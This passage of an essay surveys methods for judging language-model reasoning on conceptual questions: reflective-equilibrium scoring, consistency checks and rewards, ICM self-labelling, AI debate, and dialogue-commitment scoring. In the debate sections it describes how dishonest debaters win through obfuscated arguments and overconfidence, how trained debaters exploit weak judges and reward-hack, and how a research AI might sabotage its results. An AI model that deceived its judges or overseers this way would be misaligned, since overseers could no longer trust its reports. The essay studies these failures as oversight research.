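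Philosophers usually want more than coherence. In the method called reflective equilibrium, they go back and forth between general principles and judgements about cases, adjusting each until they fit. Beisbart, Betz and Brun turned this into a calculation in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021). Their model starts from a person's initial commitments and looks for a theory, a set of principles, together with revised commitments. It scores each combination on three qualities:

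- *Account*: how closely the commitments match what the theory implies.
- *Systematicity*: how much the theory implies with few principles. The formula is 1 − ((*n* − 1)/*m*)², where *n* is the number of sentences in the theory and *m* is the number it implies, including its own.
- *Faithfulness*: how many of the initial commitments survive.

The model picks the best theory for the current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats this until nothing changes. The total score is a weighted sum of the three qualities.

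Suppose someone initially believes they should take both boxes but give the copy $10. They could keep both judgements and use them as the theory, which scores 1 on account and faithfulness. The two sentences also imply that *C* is false, so *n* is 2, *m* is 3 and systematicity is 1 − (1/3)², or about 0.89. Or they could adopt *C* as the theory and change their mind about the copy. One principle then implies everything they believe, so account and systematicity are both 1. Reversing one of the three sentences lowers faithfulness to 1 − (1/3)², also about 0.89.

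The outcome therefore depends on whether systematicity or faithfulness has the larger weight. With Beisbart, Betz and Brun's default weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, keeping both judgements scores 0.94 and adopting *C* scores 0.99. But philosophers disagree about how much an elegant theory should count against a firm judgement.

Oddly, in a case this small, the score is also 0.99 if the person drops the judgement about the copy and makes "take both boxes" their whole theory, because any theory with one sentence gets the maximum score for systematicity.

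For either method to assess a language model, someone has to extract the map from the model's prose, which involves the same difficulties of interpretation as ASPIC+ reconstructions. Huntsman and Thomas (2025) tested part of this step by generating sentences from a known graph of which claims cohere and asking models to recover the graph. When the graph had few connections, OpenAI's small reasoning models recovered it perfectly half the time. A philosophical essay would presumably be harder, because it isn't written to fit a graph.

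### Coherent and mistaken

The main objection to consistency checks is that false beliefs can be perfectly consistent. A model that always applies causal decision theory and one that always applies evidential decision theory could both score 100 on constraints about decision theory. But they disagree about Newcomb's problem, so at least one of them is wrong. In the map above, a model that held any of the five coherent positions with complete certainty would satisfy every constraint. Andrews and Sarkar make the same point with a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

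A model can pass some consistency checks without a theory. If it answers 0.5 to every yes-or-no question, its probabilities for a claim and its negation always sum to 1, and it never rates "A and B" as more probable than A. Asking about three mutually exclusive options would reveal the inconsistency, because its answers would sum to 1.5, more than the maximum of 1. This is a good reason to use many types of constraint, as ACCoRD does.

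Extreme confidence can also look like consistency. Dragonevskiy found almost no inconsistency in Qwen2.5-7B's answers within a single question format, but nearly all its answers were close to 0 or 1. On questions about mountain heights and river lengths, where the model was apparently unsure, its answers often changed completely when the format changed or the question contained a negation.

Consistency may still be a useful sign of accuracy. Inconsistent answers can't all be right, and in both forecasting studies the more consistent models were usually more accurate. But those studies compared models of very different ability, and more capable models may be better at both accuracy and consistency. The correlation might not hold for conceptual questions, or among models of similar ability.

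In at least one field the relationship goes the other way. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) measured whether ten models agreed with their own earlier work, using tests that covered 491 concepts. Each model produced something with a stated property and then had to say whether its output had that property. For example, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then had to answer the new question. In another test, Gemini 2.5 listed features of the six-yard line on a football pitch and later denied that the line had all of them.

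They then compared these scores with how often the models repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. Models that gave more consistent answers repeated more of these mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for medical knowledge.

This result needs some caution because it rests on differences between only ten models. Within a single model, being more consistent about a concept didn't predict more mistakes involving it. Much of the effect came from one test, in which a model writes a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then has to recognise the gap. Mancoridis and Hitzig note that they haven't fully separated consistency from a tendency to say yes. A model that approves whatever it is shown would look consistent on many of their tests and miss its own errors, which might explain part of the pattern.

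Consistency checks are therefore much better for finding bad reasoning than for confirming that reasoning is good. Cooper and colleagues mostly use ACCoRD to find bad reasoning. They say that a model's inconsistency on a set of questions is a reason not to trust its reasoning about them by default.

### Consistency as a reward

Consistency can be computed without an answer key, so it is an obvious candidate for a reward. Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the guaranteed profit in training, and Dragonevskiy has tried something similar with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. One version learned only from facts with known answers, while the other also received a penalty equal to the profit a trader could guarantee from pairs of its answers.

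The penalty nearly eliminated contradictions between claims and their negations. The typical guaranteed profit was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for the model trained only on facts. But accuracy on a test of chained reasoning fell from 95% to 70% on average, and in two of the four training runs it dropped to chance. Some of the failed models answered 0.5 to everything, while others gave extreme answers that were consistent with one another but bore little relation to the truth.

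Dragonevskiy then added a penalty for errors on the claims in the consistency checks whose truth was known. Over ten runs, contradictions stayed rare, and accuracy was 85% on facts and 91% on chained reasoning, compared with 83% and 94% without the consistency penalties. Known facts alone didn't make the model's answers agree across different question formats, so the consistency penalty helped. The method was less reliable on a model with seven billion parameters, where one of four runs lost most of its accuracy on facts.

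So consistency worked as a reward only when combined with known answers. For conceptual questions, developers could mix in factual claims and hope that honesty about geography carries over to ethics. The experiments don't test this. A model might just as well learn to be consistent on every question but accurate only on those someone can check.

### Letting a model label its own data

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, got much further without known answers by rewarding a different kind of coherence. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), labels a set of examples so that the labels both avoid contradictions and make sense together to the model. The score of a set of labels is:

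*U* = *α* × *P* − *I*

*I* counts the logical contradictions. *P* measures *mutual predictability*, or how easily the model can guess each label from all the others. It is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives each label when it sees the rest. The constant *α* sets the balance between the two.

The method works roughly as follows:

1. Label a few examples, such as eight, at random.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely given the existing ones.
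3. Change labels where necessary to remove contradictions.
4. Keep the result if it raises *U*. If it lowers *U*, keep it only occasionally, and less and less often as the search goes on.
5. Fine-tune the model on the final labels.

One of the paper's examples shows why both parts of the score matter. It has two pairs of opposite statements, one about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the other about whether cheating on software tests or writing correct code is. The four statements can be labelled true or false in 16 ways, but only four of these make exactly one statement in each pair true. One of the four favours honesty and correct code, and another favours lying and cheating. Both are logically consistent and follow a clear pattern. The model selects the first because it fits the concept of harmlessness that the model learned from human text.

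The table compares the accuracy of models trained on ICM's labels with that of two alternatives. CCS is an earlier method that searches a model's internal activity for a pattern that is consistent in the way truth would be.

| Task | ICM | Correct or human labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Separating truths from common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
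| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Guessing an author's gender from blog posts | 79.7% | 80.5% | not given |

On the third task, the comparison labels came from individual people, while the test used the majority view of four people. On the fourth task, people were right only about 60% of the time.

Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a reward model, which they then used to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with high-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. So the reward signal remained useful under heavy optimisation, at least according to scores from another of Anthropic's reward models.

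Logical consistency mattered less here than the method's name might suggest. Removing it made only a moderate difference on the misconceptions task, but it was essential for comparing responses, because without it the method almost always gave every example the same label. Wen and colleagues consider mutual predictability the most important ingredient. An objection to CCS that they cite from Farquhar and colleagues (2023) helps explain why. Many prominent features other than truth also satisfy the rules of logic.

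Mutual predictability can find only concepts that are already salient in the model. Wen and colleagues showed this by testing ICM on an invented preference for poems that mention the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem favored mentioning the sun.

For conceptual questions, the more worrying case is a concept that stands out but is wrong. Suppose ICM had to label arguments about Newcomb's problem as good or bad. It could follow the judgement of either causal or evidential decision theorists. Either way, the labels would be easy to predict from one another and free of contradictions. ICM would presumably settle on whichever school's view the model could more easily extend, which may depend more on who has written most on the subject than on who is right.

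The model's idea of truth was better than popular opinion on the misconceptions task, which is somewhat reassuring. But people had already refuted those misconceptions in print, probably often in the model's training text. Neither one-boxing nor two-boxing has a refutation that both sides accept.

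## Debate between AI systems before a judge

A consistency check examines one model's answers, so a model that always takes one school's view of Newcomb's problem can pass it without anyone presenting the other school's arguments. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems this way on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. Researchers call the problem of supervising AI on such tasks scalable oversight. *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives the example of a long report on public policy, which is hard to grade for anyone who doesn't understand the science behind it.

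### The rules of the game

The simplest version has two debaters, Alice and Bob:

1. Both see a question and state their answers.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won, for example by asking who said the most useful true thing.
4. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains the other loses, and training pushes each of them to win as often as possible.

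After training, developers can simply use a debater's opening answer, without running the debate.

Suppose the question is where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have been confidently wrong after any of these statements, so the debate should continue until one side expects that nothing further would change the judge's mind.

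Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a false statement gives the opponent an easy target, and the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They say that whether it is true in a particular setting is an empirical question. The proposal also requires that training lead the debaters to this strategy and keep them there, and that the resulting systems be about as capable as ones trained without debate.

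Penalizing debaters for changing their answers fits philosophy badly. If Alice abandons Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, she loses, because her opponent's proposal of Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. Irving and colleagues accept that this would be unnatural between people, who learn from each other as they talk, but they are interested in the end of training, when both debaters already open with their best answer. Philosophers often make progress by repairing a claim after an objection, as when the stopped-clock example led them to revise the definition of knowledge. A debater that is still learning gets no reward for such repairs.

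### How one line of argument can stand in for a tree

The full case for an answer is a tree of arguments, replies and replies to those replies. If every statement has ten possible replies, a sequence of six replies can go a million ways, and the judge sees only one of them. This can be enough because each debater steers towards the weakest point they can find in the other's case. A win against a strong opponent is therefore also evidence about the branches that nobody explored.

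Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting prime numbers. There are six primes up to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose Alice says there are seven.

1. Alice has to split her total between the two halves of the range. She says there are four primes up to 8, which is true, and three from 9 to 16, which is false.
2. Bob challenges the upper half. Alice says there is one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16.
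3. Bob challenges the range from 13 to 16. Alice says there is one prime in 13 and 14, and one in 15 and 16.
4. Bob challenges the last pair. Alice says that 15 is prime.
5. The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

The judge only had to add small numbers and check whether one number was prime. Doubling the range adds one round, so a dispute about the primes up to a billion takes about 30 rounds. If Alice had given the true total, she could have given true counts for every part, and Bob could not have won by challenging any of them.

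Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, makes this more general. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. What the judge can decide then depends on who is helping:

- With no debaters, H(q) can answer the problems in the class P.
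- With one debater, who supplies evidence x for H to check, it can answer those in NP. The answer is yes if there is some x for which H(q, x) = 1.
- With a second debater, who makes a reply y, it reaches a larger class called Σ₂P. The answer is yes if Alice has some x for which H(q, x, y) = 1 *whatever* y Bob chooses.
- If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, it reaches PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

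The proof uses the fact that any problem in PSPACE can be written in the form "there is a statement by Alice such that, for every reply by Bob, there is a statement by Alice...", ending in something H can check. By definition, this is true exactly when Alice can win the debate with perfect play.

Irving and colleagues call these results only analogies. The theorem assumes perfect debaters and a judge who is right about the final step. In the dispute about primes, the final step is whether 15 is prime, which the judge can check by dividing 15 by 3. A debate about Newcomb's problem might instead end with the principle that evidence about something you can't affect is no reason to act. Narrowing a recommendation down to one principle is useful, but the judge has no comparable test of that principle and must rely on whatever decision theory they already find convincing.

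In Irving and colleagues' own experiment, the judge also saw evidence that the debaters couldn't fake, though they could select it to mislead. The judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels, and the debaters took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. They note that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

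### Flawed arguments that nobody can pin down

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people about physics questions. Dishonest debaters found many ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and decide later what the statement meant. Under the new rules, the opponent can question a saved copy of that debater, which doesn't know how the debate continued.

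Overconfidence was another problem. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a debater who gives it 99.99% looks better than an honest one 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano proposed scoring the stated probabilities instead of just declaring a winner. With a logarithmic score, the overconfident debater scores about 0.02 points higher than the honest one if the claim is true and about 5.3 points lower if it is false, so the honest debater does better on average. But this rule needs an outcome to score against, and for the principle about evidence in Newcomb's problem, the only outcome available is the judge's opinion.

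Researchers studying debate had no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which a few steps are false but there are so many steps that neither debater can tell which. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong but can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere.

Such arguments are fairly easy to construct. The dishonest debater looks for a claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. They offer this claim as support for their answer, then look for another. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand, although each one sounds reasonable.

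Barnes and Christiano give a simplified example using RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. The question is whether it has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater gives the result of a test that shows it does, with a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a suitable number X and says that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but if the honest debater could always tell which, they could find the factors, and that is extremely hard. The dishonest debater can likewise insist that a step in the honest proof is wrong without saying which. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument that one side trusts and the other says contains an error somewhere.

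A judge would probably see through this particular trick, because proving that the test works is clearly much easier than finding the factors. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Some of the honest ones had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. The two sides' probabilities for a single step differed by at most about four percentage points (nearly 100% against 96%), and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater.

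Long philosophical arguments seem just as vulnerable. If an argument has 30 independent premises and each has a 97% chance of being true, there is a 40% chance that they are all true. On an open question, the opponent also may not know whether the conclusion is false, unlike in the physics debates.

### Protocols with stronger guarantees

The 2018 theorem allows the honest debater unlimited computing power, which no real debater has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater can win by simulating an AI system for only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest debater uses exponentially many. The protocols also work for AI systems that behave randomly, a case the original method for checking a long simulation didn't cover.

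A polynomial length can still be far too long in practice. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a computation may be short in a form that an AI can judge but infeasibly long in a form that people can judge. If the length were cubed, for instance, 1,000 steps would become a billion. The debaters would then have to divide the problem into smaller ones and examine only some of them, which brings back obfuscated arguments.

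Prover-estimator debate, a protocol from 2025, requires less of the honest opponent. According to Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, it aims to reduce the risk of arguments that are persuasive but hard for the judge to evaluate. Roughly, one debater, the prover, divides the claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability without having to say where the flaw is. The prover then disputes one of these probabilities, and the debate continues on the smaller claim it was given to.

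Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of them is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator can give every step a probability of 99%. If the steps are independent, the whole argument has a 37% chance of being sound. To rebut this, the prover would have to show that the probability for a particular step is too low, but it can't tell which steps are true.

The estimator could do the same to an honest argument with 100 true steps, and the prover would then have to win a dispute over the small difference between 99% and 100%. So the guarantee holds only for stable arguments, meaning those whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of the steps change slightly. A philosophical case built on several independent considerations might be stable, but a long chain of deductions usually isn't. The honest prover also needs to know the correct answers to the smaller questions.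 In Newcomb's problem, it would need to know which decision theory is right.

### Experiments with known answers

Most early experiments let the debaters read a passage that the judge couldn't see. The standard comparison is *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge may ask it questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that judges were more accurate with two debaters than with a consultant who argued for the wrong answer half the time, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). Later in 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested weaker models as judges of stronger ones in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see the whole problem, and found smaller gains from debate. Elasky and colleagues suggest that some of the earlier benefit came from debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than from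 the judge evaluating it better.

Elasky and colleagues also argue that consultancy performs artificially badly when researchers make the consultant defend an answer it wouldn't have given. In their own experiment, no model had to argue against its own judgment. One copy of a strong model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it. After both had argued, a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The table shows how much better this judge did than one given only the proposer's argument. The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

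| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

Where debate helped, it mainly reduced the number of wrong solutions the judge accepted. This matters for training because rewarding a wrong solution reinforces the flawed reasoning that produced it.

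Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairings that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the disagreement without checking it. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

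Some judges may do better if the two models cooperate instead of debating. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreements step by step before a judge assessed the result. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average than with debate, but two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. I expect cooperation to be riskier on Newcomb's problem, because two models trained on similar texts could easily agree on the same mistake.

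The largest recent test with people gave less encouraging results for AI judges than for human ones. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules). One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one, with three turns each. Judges chose the statement they believed once before the debate and once after it.

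| Judges and procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| People, debate, then a question on a related claim | 51% | 58% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted voting | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

The improvements for individuals, for weighted voting and for GPT-5.2 were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues say the benefit for people carried over to related claims, but that result was not close to significant (p = 1.0). The people in the consultancy group also started more accurate, so they had less room to improve. After the debate, people still answered 42% of two-option questions incorrectly.

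Some groups of judges also discussed the debate among themselves. In groups of similar judges, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, even though the judges with correct answers had been more confident. In more diverse groups, those in the minority gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones. So a lie isn't always harder to defend than to refute, at least when the judges are also trying to persuade one another. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that rhetorical techniques moved people's verdicts on detective stories by an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

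These experiments used finished models. Training debaters to win gives them a stronger incentive to find the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues report that in one earlier study, reinforcement learning with a weaker model as the judge raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. However, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that debate training led to less reward hacking (raising the reward without doing the task better) than standard training on AI feedback. Measuring reward hacking requires a way to recognise bad answers that the judge has rewarded, such as an answer key in mathematics.

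### Contested claims and conceptual questions

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) is one of a few studies that come closer to the disputes that interest philosophers. Its participants judged claims about COVID-19 on which many held strong views. Debate improved accuracy by 15.2% among people with mainstream beliefs and by 4.7% among sceptics. AI judges that imitated human belief systems were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for AI judges without such personas.

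Members of the public contested these claims, but the claims had known answers. Decision theorists, by contrast, disagree about Newcomb's problem even though they know the literature and agree on the facts about the boxes.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) used subjective questions and found that models argued more persuasively for positions they already favoured. The judge was a language model, and its prior beliefs significantly influenced the results. The results are useful evidence about persuasion, but they can't show whether the more persuasive side was right.

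All the accuracy figures above depend on the researchers knowing the right answer. Suppose that 41 of 100 judges favour one-boxing in Newcomb's problem before a debate and 58 do afterwards. This would show only that the case for one-boxing was more persuasive on that occasion, whereas a shift of this size in Carro and colleagues' experiment was an improvement because it was towards the true statement.

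In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, a critic could point to an input on which a program failed, or to a coloured grid that didn't fit the pattern, and the judge could confirm the mistake. A defender of debate could say that a method that helps with code, logic and science will probably help with philosophy too, because models often carry skills over from checkable tasks to ones that are harder to check. Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for future work.

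Some philosophical objections are like this. If a judge overlooks that Aunt Dahlia's first premise only describes a belief, a debater can point this out and the judge can confirm it by rereading the premise. Debate could well help with such cases. It seems less likely to help with the disputed principle in Newcomb's problem, because the judge can understand both sides perfectly and still have nothing to check.

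### Can human judgement be the standard?

Irving and colleagues propose using the human judge's verdict as the reward, or a model trained to predict that verdict when human time is scarce. Debaters can therefore learn to exploit any systematic error in human judgement. This can happen even with an honest judge on a conceptual question such as Newcomb's problem. If the judges were decision theorists, most of whom favour two-boxing, and debate changed nobody's mind, the debater who argued for two-boxing would usually win. Since the debaters choose their own opening answers, both would learn to give whichever answer most judges already favoured.

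Nothing can replace human judgement, which is one defence of relying on it in debate. People also have to judge whether an experiment supports a theory, or whether a computer-checked proof establishes the intended theorem. But the judgements that remain after a computer has checked a proof are narrow, and almost everyone would make them the same way. The last step of a debate about Newcomb's problem requires a broader judgement, and people are more likely to disagree about it.

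A more modest defence is that debate can break a large question into small, familiar steps, and people only need to be right about those. Irving and colleagues hope this will produce honest information "far beyond the capabilities of the human judge". The agreement among the LMCA raters gives this hope some support, except where rating an objection meant deciding the original question. In those cases, breaking the question down doesn't make the judge's task easier.

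A different difficulty, raised by Barnes and Christiano, is that people can be justified in believing something without being able to set out an argument for it. An expert may be justifiably 90% confident in an answer because of concepts and instincts built up over years, but be unable to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. A judge who trusts only explicit arguments will therefore reject some well-founded beliefs, while one who accepts expert intuition has to decide whose to accept when intuitions conflict, as those of causal and evidential decision theorists do.

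How much a judge's errors matter depends on what the verdicts are used for. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) considers an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The case for trusting this system rests on four claims: it has become good at debate, being good at debate means that it is mostly honest, it stays honest once in use, and its work can tolerate some errors. The second claim depends most on the judge, because skill at debate is no evidence of honesty if false results can win. Debate could still be useful without that evidence, since a judge can learn of a real mistake from a critic that is only trying to win.

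People also disagree about whether very capable AI systems can be aligned at all. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a 90-minute debate from August 2026 between Irving, now chief scientist of an organisation called Resolution, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky said he expected "superalignment", the alignment of AI systems far more capable than people, to be beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving strongly disagreed. They later discussed scalable oversight in depth.

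Yudkowsky's opening claim is about institutions, so it is partly separate from whether a judge can recognise a good argument. Institutions could fail to use a reliable debate protocol, and capable institutions could adopt a protocol whose judges are often wrong. In the 2018 paper, Irving and his co-authors argued that debate needs extensive testing with people before anyone can trust it.

The LMCA dataset would allow one such test on conceptual questions. A weaker model could rate critiques on its own, then rate them again after two stronger models had debated the quality of each one. If debate helps, the second set of ratings should be closer to the experts' ratings. The standard would still be human judgement, though it would be the considered judgement of experts.

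## Automatic scores for dialogues, and training on them

When a judge decides a debate, the verdict is only as reliable as the judge's opinion. Philosophers and computer scientists have written rules for dialogue that are precise enough for a program to track what each speaker has said and catch some mistakes by itself. If a program could score whole dialogues this way, scoring would take few enough resources to be used in training. Two projects have tried to score language models' dialogues automatically, though both still rely on a model's judgement at some point.

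### Dialogue games and the record of commitments

In a form of disputation common in the 13th and 14th centuries, one speaker accepted a starting statement, usually a false one, and had to answer questions without contradicting himself. The modern study of such games probably began with the philosopher Charles Hamblin in 1970. *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) lists the moves that most systems share: a speaker can claim something, ask why, give reasons, concede a point, retract a claim or ask for the other side's opinion.

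A program keeps a list of each speaker's commitments. Claims, concessions and reasons add to the list, a retraction removes an item, and asking "why?" leaves the list unchanged. Commitments are public statements and need not match beliefs. Prakken's example is a defendant who argues for his innocence while knowing he is guilty. This is convenient for evaluating language models, because nobody has to work out what a model believes.

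The following exchange uses Newcomb's problem and the game in which a player and an exact copy each either keep $1 or give the other $10.

| Move | What happens | Model's commitments afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model claims that the player should take both boxes. | Take both boxes |
| 2 | The questioner asks why. | Unchanged |
| 3 | The model answers that only what a choice causes can count for or against it. | Adds: only effects count |
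| 4 | The questioner asks whether a player should give the copy $10. | Unchanged |
| 5 | The model says yes, because the copy will then give $10 too. | Adds: give the $10; the copy's matching choice is a reason to do so |
| 6 | The questioner points out that the player's choice doesn't cause the copy's, and asks the model to resolve the conflict. | The model has to drop something |

In Hamblin's system, a speaker committed to both a statement and its negation has to retract one of them when the other side demands it (Krabbe 1999, *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*). Here the model can drop either the principle from move 3 or its reason for giving the $10. Krabbe suggests that retracting a premise should also cancel the rest of the argument that used it, except the conclusion, so the model could drop the principle and still recommend both boxes.

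The questioner hasn't had to take a side on Newcomb's problem, just as in a consistency check. But a program that compares formulas wouldn't detect the conflict in ordinary prose, so a person or a model has to recognise that "the copy will then give $10 too" appeals to something the choice doesn't cause.

It is hard to decide when a speaker may retract. Discussion is pointless if speakers withdraw a premise whenever it becomes inconvenient, but a reasonable speaker must sometimes give way to a good argument. Every successful discussion ends with one side retracting its claim or the other retracting its doubts, so a score that penalised all retractions would penalise every successful discussion.

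Walton and Krabbe, in *Commitment in Dialogue*, combine Hamblin's permissive style of dialogue with a stricter tradition founded by the logician Paul Lorenzen. In their system, speakers can retract commitments with a small penalty in the main discussion, but not in the stricter exchanges within it. They also distinguish assertions, which a speaker has to defend on request, from concessions, which the other side can use as premises but the speaker need not defend. If an AI model's answer accepts for the sake of argument that the predictor is 99% accurate, that is a concession, so it would be a mistake to mark the answer down for offering no evidence for it.

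### Scoring how well a model defends its moral verdicts

*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) tests whether a model can defend its answer to a moral dilemma, whatever that answer is. The study used nine models and 200 dilemmas from the MoralChoice dataset, none of which has a clearly right option.

The challenges come from argumentation schemes, a catalogue of common patterns of reasoning developed by Douglas Walton and others. Each scheme has its own critical questions. If someone argues from the consequences of an act, for example, one can ask how likely those consequences are. The test has four phases:

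1. The model gives a verdict in its own words. The researchers separate the reasoning that came before the verdict from the justification that came with it.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identifies the main scheme in each of these two texts and rewords its critical questions to fit the dilemma.
3. The model answers the questions.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 score the answers.

The judges consider whether each answer's claims are reasonable to believe, are relevant to the conclusion, and give enough reason to accept it. They then rate the defence as a whole in a similar way. Each criterion gets 0 if the defence doesn't meet it, 0.5 if it partly does and 1 if it fully does. A defence fails if it gets 0 on any criterion. The judges also rate the stability of the model's commitments from 0 to 1, but this rating doesn't count towards the average score or the failure rate.

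| Model | Average score | Commitment stability | Defences that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 1.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 11.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 7.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 0.91 | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 0.91 | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 54.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 0.91 | 10.3% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 12.8% |
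| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 50.6% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have the same average, but Claude failed about 13 times as often, so the ranking depends heavily on whether one compares averages or failure rates. Nearly all of Claude's failures were for not giving sufficient reason. Some of Llama's low scores came from formatting errors that interfered with the test.

Outright contradictions like the one in the six-move exchange were rare. The judges found that a model had contradicted or abandoned its original argument in 2.1% of cases. Weak defences were about as long as strong ones, but they used hedging words like "may", "might" and "perhaps" roughly 50% more often.

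Hedging is sometimes justified. Suppose a model recommends breaking a promise to save a life, and is then asked about the possibility that nobody's life was in danger. It should probably answer that it would then keep the promise. Henselmans and colleagues left commitment stability out of the score because a change of position can be legitimate. But stability still correlated at 0.49 with the overall sufficiency rating, so the score seems to favour firmness anyway, though part of the correlation may come from the judges' general impression of each defence. The researchers acknowledge that their rubric can't distinguish a justified qualification from an evasive one.

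It is easier to tell whether a change of mind was a mistake when the question has a known answer. *Who Flips?* (2026) challenged models' correct answers with plausible but wrong arguments, and found that models abandoned them more often on topics such as moral disputes and professional law than in mathematics. The dilemmas in MoralChoice have no answer key, so nobody can use one to identify which concessions were mistakes.

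The two judges agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6% of cases. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because about 82% of defences passed, and two judges who each passed that share at random would agree roughly 70% of the time. People reviewed and settled only the disputed cases, which leaves open whether experts would agree with the judges on the others.

Unexpectedly, models defended their earlier reasoning slightly better than their final justification, by 0.04 or less on each criterion. This may be because a model defending its reasoning could see both texts. Each model with readable reasoning used a different scheme in the two texts on at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the justifications, so scoring only the visible answer may give a misleading picture of how a model decides.

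### Ranking debaters like web pages

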